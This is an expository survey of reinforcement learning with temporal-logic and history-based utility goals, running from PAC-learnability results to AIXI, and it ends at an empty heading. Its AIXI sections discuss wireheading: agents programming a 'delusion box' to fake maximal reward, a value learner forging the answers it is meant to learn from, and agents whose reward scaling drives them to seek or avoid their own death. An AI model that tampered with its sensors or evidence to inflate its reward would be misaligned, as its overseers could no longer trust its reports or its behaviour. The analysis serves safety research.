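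An ordinary finite automaton is enough for an LTLf goal, although it can be doubly exponential in size. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that an LTLf goal is a goal of reaching certain states, in this case product states in which the automaton accepts. Bozkurt and colleagues observe that such goals translate directly into rewards. The agent can receive 1 at the end if the automaton accepts and 0 if it doesn't. If every episode lasts 20 steps, this reward always arrives at the same time, so discounting shrinks every policy's value by the same factor and can't change which is best. If the length varies, discounting favours finishing early.

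The designer must also decide who ends the history. A robot that may stop at any time can satisfy G(not server) by stopping at once. Given the full mail formula, it can stop as soon as it reaches the office with the mail, and the prohibition on the server room doesn't restrict what it does afterwards.

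## Which goals over histories can be learned

Choosing a discount factor for an LTL goal is hard when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. In 2021, Yang and colleagues proved the more general result that for most kinds of LTL goal, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after any fixed amount of experience.

Their standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps it takes in the environment may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

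An LTL goal is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a history satisfies it. An agent can PAC-learn "stay out of the server room for 100 steps", but not "never enter the server room" or "eventually reach the office".

### Two buildings that look the same

The core of the proof is a pair of mirror-image MDPs. For the mail robot, these could be two buildings, in each of which it starts in a lobby with two buttons and must press one at every step. In the first building, each press of the left button has probability p of sending the robot to the office, and each press of the right button has probability p of sending it to the server room. In the second building, the buttons are swapped. If a press doesn't send the robot to a room, it stays in the lobby. The robot can't leave either room, though it can start again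 from the lobby during training.

The goal is to reach the office eventually. In each building, the best policy keeps pressing the button that leads to the office and succeeds with probability 1. Whenever a press moves the robot, the same press in the other building would have moved it to the opposite room, so any policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1. If ε is below ½, no policy is within ε of optimal in both buildings.

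Training looks the same in both buildings until a press moves the robot. The probability that at least one of N presses moves it is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 1% if p is one in a million and N is 10,000. The other 99% of the time, the learner can only guess which building it is in, so in at least one of them it returns a bad policy with probability at least 49.5%.

More training helps for any particular p. To reduce the failure probability to δ, the learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1.6 million samples if p is one in a million and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. But the algorithm has to set the number of samples, N, without knowing p, and for every N there is some p so small that N samples aren't enough. The bound holds even if the learner can place the robot in any state and try any action there.

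The same two buildings rule out learning "never enter the server room", because the robot ends up in one room or the other with probability 1. For other formulas, Yang and colleagues change the labels. Every formula that isn't finitary has some history along which the verdict could still change after any number of steps. For "keep coming back to the office", one such history has the robot in the office at every step, since it could always leave for good later. For this formula, they would label the lobby and one of the rooms "office" and leave the other room unlabelled. The formula is then true exactly when the robot ends up in the labelled room, and the learner again has to find out which button leads there.

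Conversely, a finitary formula has an automaton that determines within some number of steps H whether the formula is satisfied. The product of this automaton and the MDP is a problem with a deadline and a reward of 1 for success, for which PAC algorithms exist. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples they need grows at most as the fourth power of H, so doubling the deadline could require up to about 16 times as much experience.

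Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, which combined five ways of turning formulas into rewards with three standard learning methods. In an environment like the lobby, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and estimated how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of optimal. The number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell. They got similar results in a grid world where the robot sometimes fails to move and some squares trap it. These tests show that the problem already appears at probabilities such as one in a hundred, though they can't rule out a better algorithm.

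### Small errors over an endless run

Alur and colleagues proved a related result at about the same time, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications as a class. Their proof needs only one safety goal that agents can't learn, whereas Yang and colleagues' theorem covers every formula that isn't finitary. But the example in Alur and colleagues' proof makes it easier to see why learning fails.

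Suppose the robot has to park permanently in one of two bays. One is level. The other slopes, and a robot parked there has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of rolling into the server room. It stays out of the server room for 1,000 steps with probability 99.9%, for 10 million steps with probability 0.005%, and forever with probability 0. A learner that estimates the chance of rolling as zero is wrong by only 0.000001, but its policy may choose the sloping bay and score 0 when the level bay would have scored 1.

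Alur and colleagues call a goal robust if small enough errors in the estimated probabilities cause only a small loss. Discounted rewards are robust, but safety goals and long-run average rewards are not. This is why Le and colleagues' exact translation of LTL into average rewards doesn't make LTL goals PAC-learnable.

### Continuous utility functions

The 2021 theorem concerns goals that are either true or false of a history. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a condition that applies to utility functions in general. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of an infinite history determines the history's value to any desired precision. That is, for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other.

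Discounted reward meets this condition. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the returns of two histories that agree on the first H steps can differ by at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ), which shrinks to 0 as H grows. With γ = 0.99, the first 917 steps determine the return to within 0.01.

The goal "eventually reach the office" is not continuous. A history in which the robot never arrives has value 0. But for any number of steps H, another history has the same first H steps and then visits the office, so its value is 1. When the only possible values are 0 and 1, two values within ½ of each other must be equal, so continuity requires that the first H steps determine the value for some H. The continuous LTL goals are therefore exactly the finitary ones.

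Yang and colleagues prove that every continuous utility function is PAC-learnable if only the amount of experience counts, and that every computable one is PAC-learnable even if computing time counts too. A utility function is computable if a program can approximate its value to any desired accuracy after reading finitely many steps of the history. Computable utility functions are always continuous. A program can also find a suitable H by running the approximation on all sequences of length 1, then 2, and so on, until it reaches a length beyond which the approximation never needs to read.

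The proof cuts each history off after H steps. The learner scores those steps as if one fixed state and action followed forever, and applies an algorithm for problems that last a fixed number of steps. If the cut changes each value by at most ε/3 and the algorithm gets within ε/3 of the best score on the shortened problem, the policy it finds is within ε of optimal on the original problem.

This shows that learning is possible, but the construction can be impractical because it treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state. With four possible moves at each of 917 steps, there are about 10⁵⁵² sequences of moves. Reward machines avoid this by merging histories, so they would be used for the mail robot instead of the general construction.

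Yang and colleagues apply their result to three kinds of goal whose learnability was an open question: reward machines with discounting, Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors, and a discounted version of LTL. The result for the second is consistent with the 2021 theorem, even though Bozkurt and colleagues designed their scheme for LTL goals, because the agent learns the scheme for fixed discount factors, and no fixed values match the LTL formula in every environment.

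The problem appears in the lobby example if reaching the office earns a reward of 1, p is one in a million and γ is 0.99. Pressing the office button forever is then worth only about 0.0001, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 doesn't need to learn which button is which. The value reaches ½ only when γ is about 0.999999, and with γ that high, rewards a million steps away still matter.

Continuity is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give the example of a goal that assigns 0 to the single sequence abaabaaab…, whose runs of a keep getting longer, and 1 to every other sequence. This discontinuous goal is trivial to learn because a policy with finite memory has no chance of producing that exact sequence. They know of no goal like it in the literature, and conjecture that their condition covers most or all of the PAC-learnable goals that researchers have proposed.

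### Ways round the impossibility

A deadline makes any goal finitary. The designer could replace "eventually reach the office" with "reach the office within 1,000 steps", but the deadline affects which policies count as good. In the lobby, if p is one in a million, even the best policy meets this deadline only 0.1% of the time. Every policy is therefore within 0.1 percentage points of optimal, and the learner may return any of them. A prohibition with a deadline no longer applies after the deadline passes.

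Another option is for the designer to know a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. If an action has another possible outcome, the probability of not seeing it in n tries is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ, so a long run without a new outcome is evidence that there isn't one. Getting this bound below 1% takes 459 tries if p_min is 0.01, and about 4.6 million if p_min is one in a million.

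*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes knowledge of a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. An agent that always takes the same action in the same state eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves. T is long enough that, for any such policy, a run of T steps visits every state in one of these sets at least twice with probability at least 1 − ε. The algorithm treats any action it has tried too few times as if it led straight to success, which gives the agent a reason to try it. The algorithm stops when its policy can no longer reach such an action within T steps.

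With high probability, the result is within 6ε of optimal, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the other quantities. But in the lobby, T is about 3 million steps if p is one in a million and ε is 0.05, so the number of samples still depends on p through T. A designer who knows p_min can calculate an upper limit for T, but the limit may be too large to be useful. With 25 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 10²⁷ steps.

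Perez and colleagues also mention an earlier method that requires the learner to know which transitions are possible. Knowing this would solve the lobby example at once. It isn't enough on its own if both buttons can lead to either room and only the odds differ, because the learner still has to wait for the robot to move. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) studies learning in two-player games using another quantity, the expected conditional distance, which is roughly the average length of a run that reaches its target.

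Discounted logics change the meaning of the formula instead. In geometric LTL, which Littman, Topcu and colleagues introduced in 2017, each operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. "Eventually office" is true if the robot reaches the office before the operator expires, and "always not server" is true if the robot stays out of the server room until the operator expires. This is the third goal that Yang and colleagues prove to be PAC-learnable.

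Expiry weakens the prohibition. If the chance of expiry is 1% per step, a robot that enters the server room at step 500 still scores 99.3%, because the prohibition has almost certainly expired by then. Formulas with several operators may also need much longer histories. For a tolerance of 0.01, Yang and colleagues' bound on H is 459 steps for one such operator and about 46,000 for two.

A designer can also settle for a guarantee that holds only in the limit. Palasamudram and colleagues do this for goals of reaching certain states, which are also the core of the calculation for other LTL goals. At stage k, their algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as its guess for p_min, its tolerance and its failure probability. In the lobby, with p at one in a million, the guess first falls below p at stage 20. Once the guess is low enough, every stage has a PAC guarantee. Once the tolerance is also smaller than the gap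 between the best policy and the next-best, any policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every later policy is optimal.

This guarantee is stronger than Le and colleagues', under which the policies' values only approach the optimum, and stronger than a 2025 result by Majumdar and colleagues, which allows infinitely many suboptimal policies. But the agent never finds out which stage is the last to fail. On nine standard benchmarks, the algorithm's policies typically reached their final quality by stage 2. On one of them, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best value began to close only around stage 16, so it had a good policy long before it could show that the policy was good. An algorithm can report such bounds along with its policy, but in the worst case they run from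 0 to 1 and give no information about the best value.

The impossibility theorem rules out guarantees that hold across all environments, but agents can still learn LTL goals in environments without very rare, important transitions. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports that an agent starting with a probability distribution over possible environments learned from fewer samples than a method that doesn't build a model, for goals with and without a deadline.

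### Planning with a known model

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can solve the lobby problem immediately, however small p is. If the agent also sees the full state, the method based on end components finds an optimal policy for any LTL goal. As Palasamudram and colleagues explain, the states from which the agent can satisfy the goal with probability 1 depend only on which transitions are possible. The method needs the exact probabilities only to work out how best to reach those states.

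Planning becomes much harder if the agent sees only part of the state. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that several such problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time. One is whether an agent can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1, which is undecidable even if the agent observes nothing. Another is whether an agent can, with probability 1, satisfy a persistence goal such as eventually staying out of the server room for good.

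The problem is hard because the agent has to act on its belief, the probability of each state given what it has observed, and there can be infinitely many beliefs even with two states. Belly and colleagues show that recording only which states are possible can give wrong answers. For example, if the robot is in a dark corridor and sooner or later slips into the server room without noticing, its list of possible locations stays the same forever, while the probability that it is still in the corridor falls towards 0.

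They prove that the shortcut works for some goals if, with probability 1, the observations reveal the exact state again and again. A system that resets from time to time with a visible signal has this property. In one of their examples, though, a system with 32 states takes at least a billion steps to reveal its state.

*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) identifies which questions an algorithm can answer when the designer knows only a range for each transition probability. In its model, an adversary picks the worst values at every step and may itself see only part of the state. The table shows how long it takes to decide whether a suitable policy exists when the adversary sees the full state.

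| Goal | Probability 1, full observation | Probability 1, partial observation | At least a given probability, partial observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the server room | Linear time | Exponential time | Undecidable |
| Eventually reach the office | Linear time | Exponential time | Undecidable |
| Keep coming back to the office | Quadratic time | Exponential time | Undecidable |
| Eventually stay at the charger for good | Quadratic time | Undecidable | Undecidable |

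With full observation, algorithms can also answer the question in the last column for all four goals. Partial observation is therefore a bigger obstacle here than uncertainty about the probabilities. If the adversary also sees only part of the state, nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide if the agent can reach the office, or keep returning to it, with probability 1.

Restricting the agent's memory can make an undecidable question decidable. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) considers whether policies with a small memory can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1. An algorithm can decide this, though probably not quickly in every case. A policy with more memory might still succeed where all small-memory policies fail.

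Continuity helps with planning as well as learning. If the model is known and the utility function is computable, a planner can cut histories off at H steps, which leaves finitely many deterministic policies to compare. It can get within any chosen ε of the best value, even if the agent sees only part of the state. But the number of policies can grow doubly exponentially with H, so comparing them one by one is practical only for very short histories.

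## AIXI with a utility function over histories

AIXI, the idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has to learn a model of its environment in order to plan. At the start it assumes only that the environment is computable, meaning that some program could simulate it. The standard version maximises a sum of rewards, and later researchers replaced the rewards with a utility function over histories.

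### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) explains how AIXI uses this history to choose its next action.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and output percepts. It starts with every program a universal computer can run and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. AIXI discards any program whose output differs from the percepts it has received. The weights of the remaining programs determine ξ(e | h, a), the probability of percept e after history h and action a. In an essentially equivalent definition, the hypotheses are probabilistic environments with weights 2^−K, where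 K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for it.

AIXI then looks ahead to the end of its lifetime. The value of a history is

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V(hae)],

where r is the reward in percept e, hae is the history extended by one cycle, and V is 0 when the lifetime is over. Written out in full, the formula alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts.

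The order matters because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action. Suppose the mail is in the left locker with probability 0.8 and in the right one with probability 0.2, and the robot has two steps left. Finding the mail gives a utility of 1, and opening the wrong locker jams both. The robot can also spend a step reading a notice that shows which locker has the mail. If it had to fix both actions in advance, its expected utility would be at most 0.8. If it reads the notice before choosing a locker, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. AIXI therefore explores when it expects the information to increase its utility, without a separate exploration bonus, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*.

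AIXI doesn't assume that its environment has the Markov property, so the next percept may depend on anything in the history. No history ever repeats, but AIXI can still learn because it eliminates programs that make wrong predictions instead of counting visits to states. Each program makes predictions for many histories, so one observation that contradicts a program rules out all of that program's predictions.

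The rewards needn't be Markov either. An environment can compute each reward from the whole history, so AIXI could learn to fetch the mail before going to the office. But its goal is still a sum of rewards that the environment has to supply.

Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is optimal only on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the same weights, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a badly chosen prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally. For instance, if the prior gives too much weight to environments where a certain action ends all reward, AIXI may never try that action and never discover that it is harmless. Adding deliberate exploration can fix this.

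### From rewards to utilities

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines a more general agent, which maximises the expected sum of a utility function u, applied to the history at each step and weighted by how far ahead that step is. If u is the latest reward, this is an ordinary reward-maximising agent, of which AIXI is a special case. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) replaces the sum with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. The formula above then no longer contains r, and V(h) equals u(h) at the end of the lifetime.

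Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should also be uncertain about which utility function is right. According to *Value learning*, he objected to plain reinforcement learning because an agent may maximise its reward in ways that diverge from what people value. Under his rule, which *Value learners & wireheading* also describes, the agent scores each possible future history with every candidate utility function and weights each score by that function's probability given the history.

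Suppose the mail robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the first office wants the mail and a 40% chance that the second does. Delivering to the first office immediately has an expected utility of 0.6. Asking first raises it to 1, ignoring any loss from delay, because the robot learns which office is right in every resulting history. However, this works only if the probabilities respond properly to evidence. If they respond to an answer regardless of its source, the robot can forge whichever answer is easier to satisfy.

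### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau use an imaginary device called a delusion box to study forged evidence. The box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. As part of each action, the agent programs the box, which can replace any observation with another. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

A reward-maximising agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step, while not using it gives at most p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is about 67% if r̄ is 0.5 and 91% if r̄ is 0.9. An agent that explores can become confident enough that the box exists to pass the threshold.

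The goal-seeking agent, which scores 1 when its observations meet its goal, is even more likely to choose the box. Each step of delay halves the value. The mail robot needs 12 steps to see the mail room and then the office, which gives a value of 2⁻¹². With the box it can show itself both rooms in two steps, which gives p × 2⁻², where p is the probability it assigns to the box existing. It will therefore choose the box if p is more than about 0.1%. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for predicting its next observation correctly, uses the box to show itself a predictable sequence.

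The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which Orseau (2011) proposed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* as an explorer that needs no external rewards. It gains utility by ruling out possible environments. The agent learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it programmed itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box. Hibbard replies that this utility function is too specialised for most purposes people have in mind.

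Ring and Orseau give informal arguments for most of these claims. They also consider a simplified case in which the environment can overwrite the agent's code. Because the box guarantees maximum reward, the reward-maximising agent can lose reward only if its code changes, so the optimal version behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

The agent has a reason to use the box because a utility function on observations assigns the same utility to being in the office and to seeing an identical picture of it. Including actions in the function's input helps in principle, since programming the box is an action and the function could give 0 to every history that contains it. But the designer would have to identify in advance every action that tampers with the sensors, and Ring and Orseau's agent has to discover which part of its actions controls the box.

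### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard's agent avoids this problem by scoring the model that it has learned from its history. The calculation has two steps:

1. The agent finds the program q that best explains its history, by maximising P(h | q) × 2^−|q|, where |q| is the program's length.
2. It computes u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), where z ranges over the possible histories of the program's internal states.

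Suppose one of these internal states records whether the mail has reached the office. Two histories could end with the robot seeing the office. In the first, it walked there with the mail, and in the second, it stayed in its corner and programmed the box. Under a good model, the probability of a delivery might be 95% in the first history and almost 0 in the second. If a delivery is worth 1, the utilities are about 0.95 and 0, so the robot gains nothing by deceiving itself.

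The agent starts without a model, so Hibbard gives it a separate training goal while it learns one. The designer must therefore describe the things that matter, perhaps with text or pictures, before knowing how the model will represent them. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or has to keep searching. Cole Wyeth describes a related difficulty for AIXI in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. A program can predict AIXI's percepts very well without computing what happens out of AIXI's sight, so a designer can't expect the program to contain a simulated person for every real one.

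An inaccurate model causes simpler problems, as in Hibbard's example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer (*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*). His 2012 paper supports the proposal with two worked examples but doesn't prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

### Why the utility function must be continuous

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) rigorously define AIXI for a wide class of utility functions. Their agent keeps AIXI's weighted mixture of environments but can maximise the expected value of any non-negative, continuous utility function on histories. Wyeth cautions in *AIXI with general utility functions* that he and Hutter didn't try to find a utility function that is both safe and useful, and that he doesn't expect finding one to be easy.

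Continuity, which made goals learnable in finite environments, is needed here to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter give an example without continuity in which no policy is optimal. An agent can wait or act at each step, and the first time it acts, at step t, it earns 1 − 1/t. It earns nothing else, and there is no discounting. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting at step 10 earns 0.9. Acting one step later would always earn more, but an agent that waits forever earns 0.

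This utility function isn't continuous because the utility remains undetermined however many steps the agent waits. Discounting makes it continuous. For example, if each step multiplies the reward by 0.9, the best time to act is step 4.

The proof that continuity is enough for an optimal policy to exist requires finitely many actions and percepts. It starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the best possible value. Infinitely many of them share the same first action, infinitely many of those also agree on the second step, and so on. These shared choices define a limiting policy. If the utility function is continuous, policies that agree for long enough have nearly the same value, so the limiting policy attains the best value. In the example, the policies "act at step 2", "act at step 3" and so on have values close to 1, but their limit, "never act", has value 0.

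An optimal policy can exist even when the utility function isn't continuous. "Eventually reach the office" is a discontinuous goal, but the mail robot has an optimal policy for it if the robot can walk there.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI has a further complication that doesn't arise in an ordinary MDP, because some programs print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another. AIXI can't exclude these programs in advance, because no algorithm can identify them all.

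Suppose programs with 50% of the total weight predict that the robot will see mail next, programs with 30% predict an empty locker, and the remaining 20% never print another percept. The probabilities of the next percepts then add up to 0.8. Mathematicians call a probability assignment that can add up to less than 1 a semimeasure, and the missing 0.2 is its semimeasure loss. A utility function on infinite histories doesn't determine what the missing 0.2 contributes to the expected utility.

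*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying, since an agent that receives no further percepts can take no further actions. The paper proves that a reward-maximising agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0.

The agent's choices therefore depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 at every step while it survives. Since death is worth 0, the agent avoids it. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, survival brings −0.4 per step but death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die at once. With ordinary probabilities, which sum to 1, subtracting the same amount from every reward wouldn't change any decision. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards to make an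 AI destroy itself if it becomes capable enough, but acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous too.

They also find that AIXI underestimates the risks it has survived. Suppose it gives equal probability to a safe environment and to one that is identical except for a 10% risk of death at every step. If it survives 20 steps, the risky environment's probability falls to about 11%, because surviving that long is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, as likely there as in the safe one. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step tends to 0 even if the true risk doesn't. But this applies only to actions it takes, so if it never jumps off a cliff, it may go on believing that jumping would be fatal.

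### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter use what they call a perilous environment to show how much depends on this interpretation. At every step, the agent chooses 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward, but choosing 2 has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

An agent gets ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 if it always chooses 1. If it always chooses 2, the reward of 2 at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ and arrives with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so the value is 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔. If the missing probability means death, choosing 1 is better.

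Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. A program that prints nothing more has stopped making predictions, which doesn't have to mean that the world has ended. Any way of distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations is then compatible with the agent's beliefs. They use the Choquet integral to calculate each policy's expected utility under the distribution that makes it lowest, and the agent picks the policy for which this value is highest.

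In the perilous environment, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. An agent that always chooses 2 gets at least 1 at each step, and 2 with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Choosing 2 is now better, because its value is 1 + ⅓ = 4/3 by Wyeth and Hutter's formula, although they note only that it is higher than ⅔.

A third option is normalisation, which scales up the remaining predictions so that they add up to 1. In the locker example, the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. With normalisation, the history in the perilous environment never ends.

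| Treatment of the missing probability | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | ⅔ |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

The death and ignorance readings give the same values if the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then adds nothing. They differ if rewards can be negative. Suppose the mail robot gets −1 for each step in the server room and 0 otherwise. If a history ends early, the death reading counts each remaining step as 0, while the ignorance reading counts each as −1, as if the robot spent it in the server room. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the decisions of an agent that uses the ignorance reading, because the value of the worst continuation falls by the same amount as the value of any other.

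For more general goals, the death reading requires the designer to assign a utility to every history that might end early, whereas under the ignorance reading these utilities follow from those of the infinite histories.

Wyeth argues against interpreting the end of a program's output as the agent's death. A program may stop printing at a point that has nothing to do with danger to the agent. AIXI could also predict that its body will be destroyed without predicting that its percepts will end. It might expect its sensors to go dark and its actions to stop having any effect while the history continues.

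Wyeth isn't convinced that ignorance justifies pessimism, though. A commenter on the essay defends some pessimism because AIXI can't optimise what it is ignorant about, so the results there will probably be worse than where it can. Wyeth finds some support for normalisation in a result about partly adversarial sequences, where a normalised predictor can learn to predict certain bits but an unnormalised one fails.

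### What can be computed

No program can compute exact AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, a computable environment could run that program to predict AIXI's next action. The environment could then give a reward of 0 for as long as AIXI takes the predicted actions and a reward of 1 forever after any other action. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing to take the predicted actions. But this environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses, with some positive weight w, so deviating is worth at least w. AIXI would eventually do better by deviating, which contradicts the assumption that its policy was optimal.

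Leike and Hutter also measure how uncomputable AIXI is, using a scale called the arithmetical hierarchy. At level 1, an ordinary program computes the answer. At level 2, which they call limit computable, a program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the answer, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Higher levels require an oracle that solves the halting problem. The table gives the lowest level at which they could place each agent.

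| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, counting all rewards received | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end, fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end, infinite horizon | 4 | 3 |

Accepting a near-optimal policy lowers the difficulty by one level because the agent no longer has to detect exact ties. Good enough approximations will eventually show which of two actions is better if their values differ, but no finite amount of calculation is guaranteed to show that the values are equal.

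The last two rows use Hutter's original definition of value, which ignores rewards in histories that end. This definition can strangely favour an action that earns 0.01 and then zeros forever over one that earns 1 and then ends the history. Counting all rewards favours the action that earns 1, and also makes a near-optimal infinite-horizon agent limit-computable. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, finds the same two levels, 3 and 2, for knowledge-seeking agents with a finite horizon.

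Wyeth and Hutter extend this analysis to general utility functions. Under the ignorance reading, they prove that a program can approximate the optimal value from below, with estimates that rise towards it and never exceed it, if the utility function is continuous and can itself be approximated from below. The estimates never fall because each new percept that a program prints moves some probability from a shorter history to a longer one. The worst continuation of the longer history is at least as good as that of the shorter one, since every continuation of the longer history also continues the shorter one.

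This can fail under the death reading. If the designer gives high utility to histories that end early, the estimate falls whenever a program that seemed to have stopped prints another percept. The ignorance reading has only a limited advantage, however, because a near-optimal AIXI needs only a limit-computable value. Wyeth and Hutter's result therefore doesn't move near-optimal AIXI to a lower level.

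Practical approximations consider far fewer hypotheses. Hutter describes one, MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error without being told the rules. Genewein and colleagues report that other algorithms are guaranteed to get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but that simple versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each further improvement.

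## Unbounded utilities

AIXI can pursue many goals over histories, but some of these goals have no highest possible score. A goal about the mail robot's final square assigns at most 25 values, and one of them is the highest. If a goal's score is the total number of paperclips the agent ever makes, the score can be arbitrarily large, because in an endless history there is always time to make more.

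Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition rules out unbounded totals if there are finitely many actions and percepts. If the utility function is continuous, then for some H, the first H steps of any history determine its utility to within 1. There are only finitely many sequences of H steps, so utility is bounded. Discounting can also bound the total. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that makes at most one paperclip per step can't score more than 100. But the utility of each step has to be bounded too, as *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) makes explicit. If the agent's output doubles at every step, its discounted total still grows without limit.

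### The St Petersburg gamble

An agent can rank certain outcomes by an unbounded utility function without difficulty. The trouble starts when it has to average over uncertain ones. In the St Petersburg gamble, which dates from the eighteenth century, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Suppose the prize is 2 paperclips if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, and 2ⁿ if it comes on toss n. The expected number of paperclips is

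½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

If the game stops after 10 tosses and gives nothing when all of them are tails, the expected number of paperclips is 10. With a limit of 1,000 tosses, it is 1,000. The unlimited gamble is better than each of these limited ones, so an agent that values every paperclip equally prefers it to any fixed number of paperclips. Yet it gives 4 or fewer three times out of four, and it never gives an infinite number. Russell and Isaacs (2020) stress in *Infinite Prospects* that the gamble is worth more than any prize it could give.

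A ceiling on utility gives the gamble a finite value. If paperclips beyond 1,024 add no utility, the first ten terms still add 1 each and all the later terms together add 1, for a total of 11. With a ceiling of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, the value is still only 101.

Even if nobody offers it this gamble, an agent that considers every computable environment faces a worse problem, because some of those environments have enormous payoffs.

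### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for an agent that chooses one input to an unknown function and gets utility from the output. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the proof to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, as AIXI does. The later theorem has three premises:

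1. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability. A program can calculate, from the environment's code, a positive number that this probability is never below.
2. Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of percepts.
3. Utility is computably unbounded from above. That is, some program reads finite beginnings of histories and, for at least some of them, outputs a utility that every continuation is sure to reach. There is no upper limit to these guaranteed utilities.

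AIXI's simplicity weights fit the first premise. One utility function that fits the third is the number of paperclips the agent sees before a stop signal, or 0 if the signal never comes. Once the agent has seen a million paperclips and then the signal, a utility of a million is guaranteed.

By the theorem, every policy then has infinite or undefined expected utility. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Either way, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

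### How the proof works

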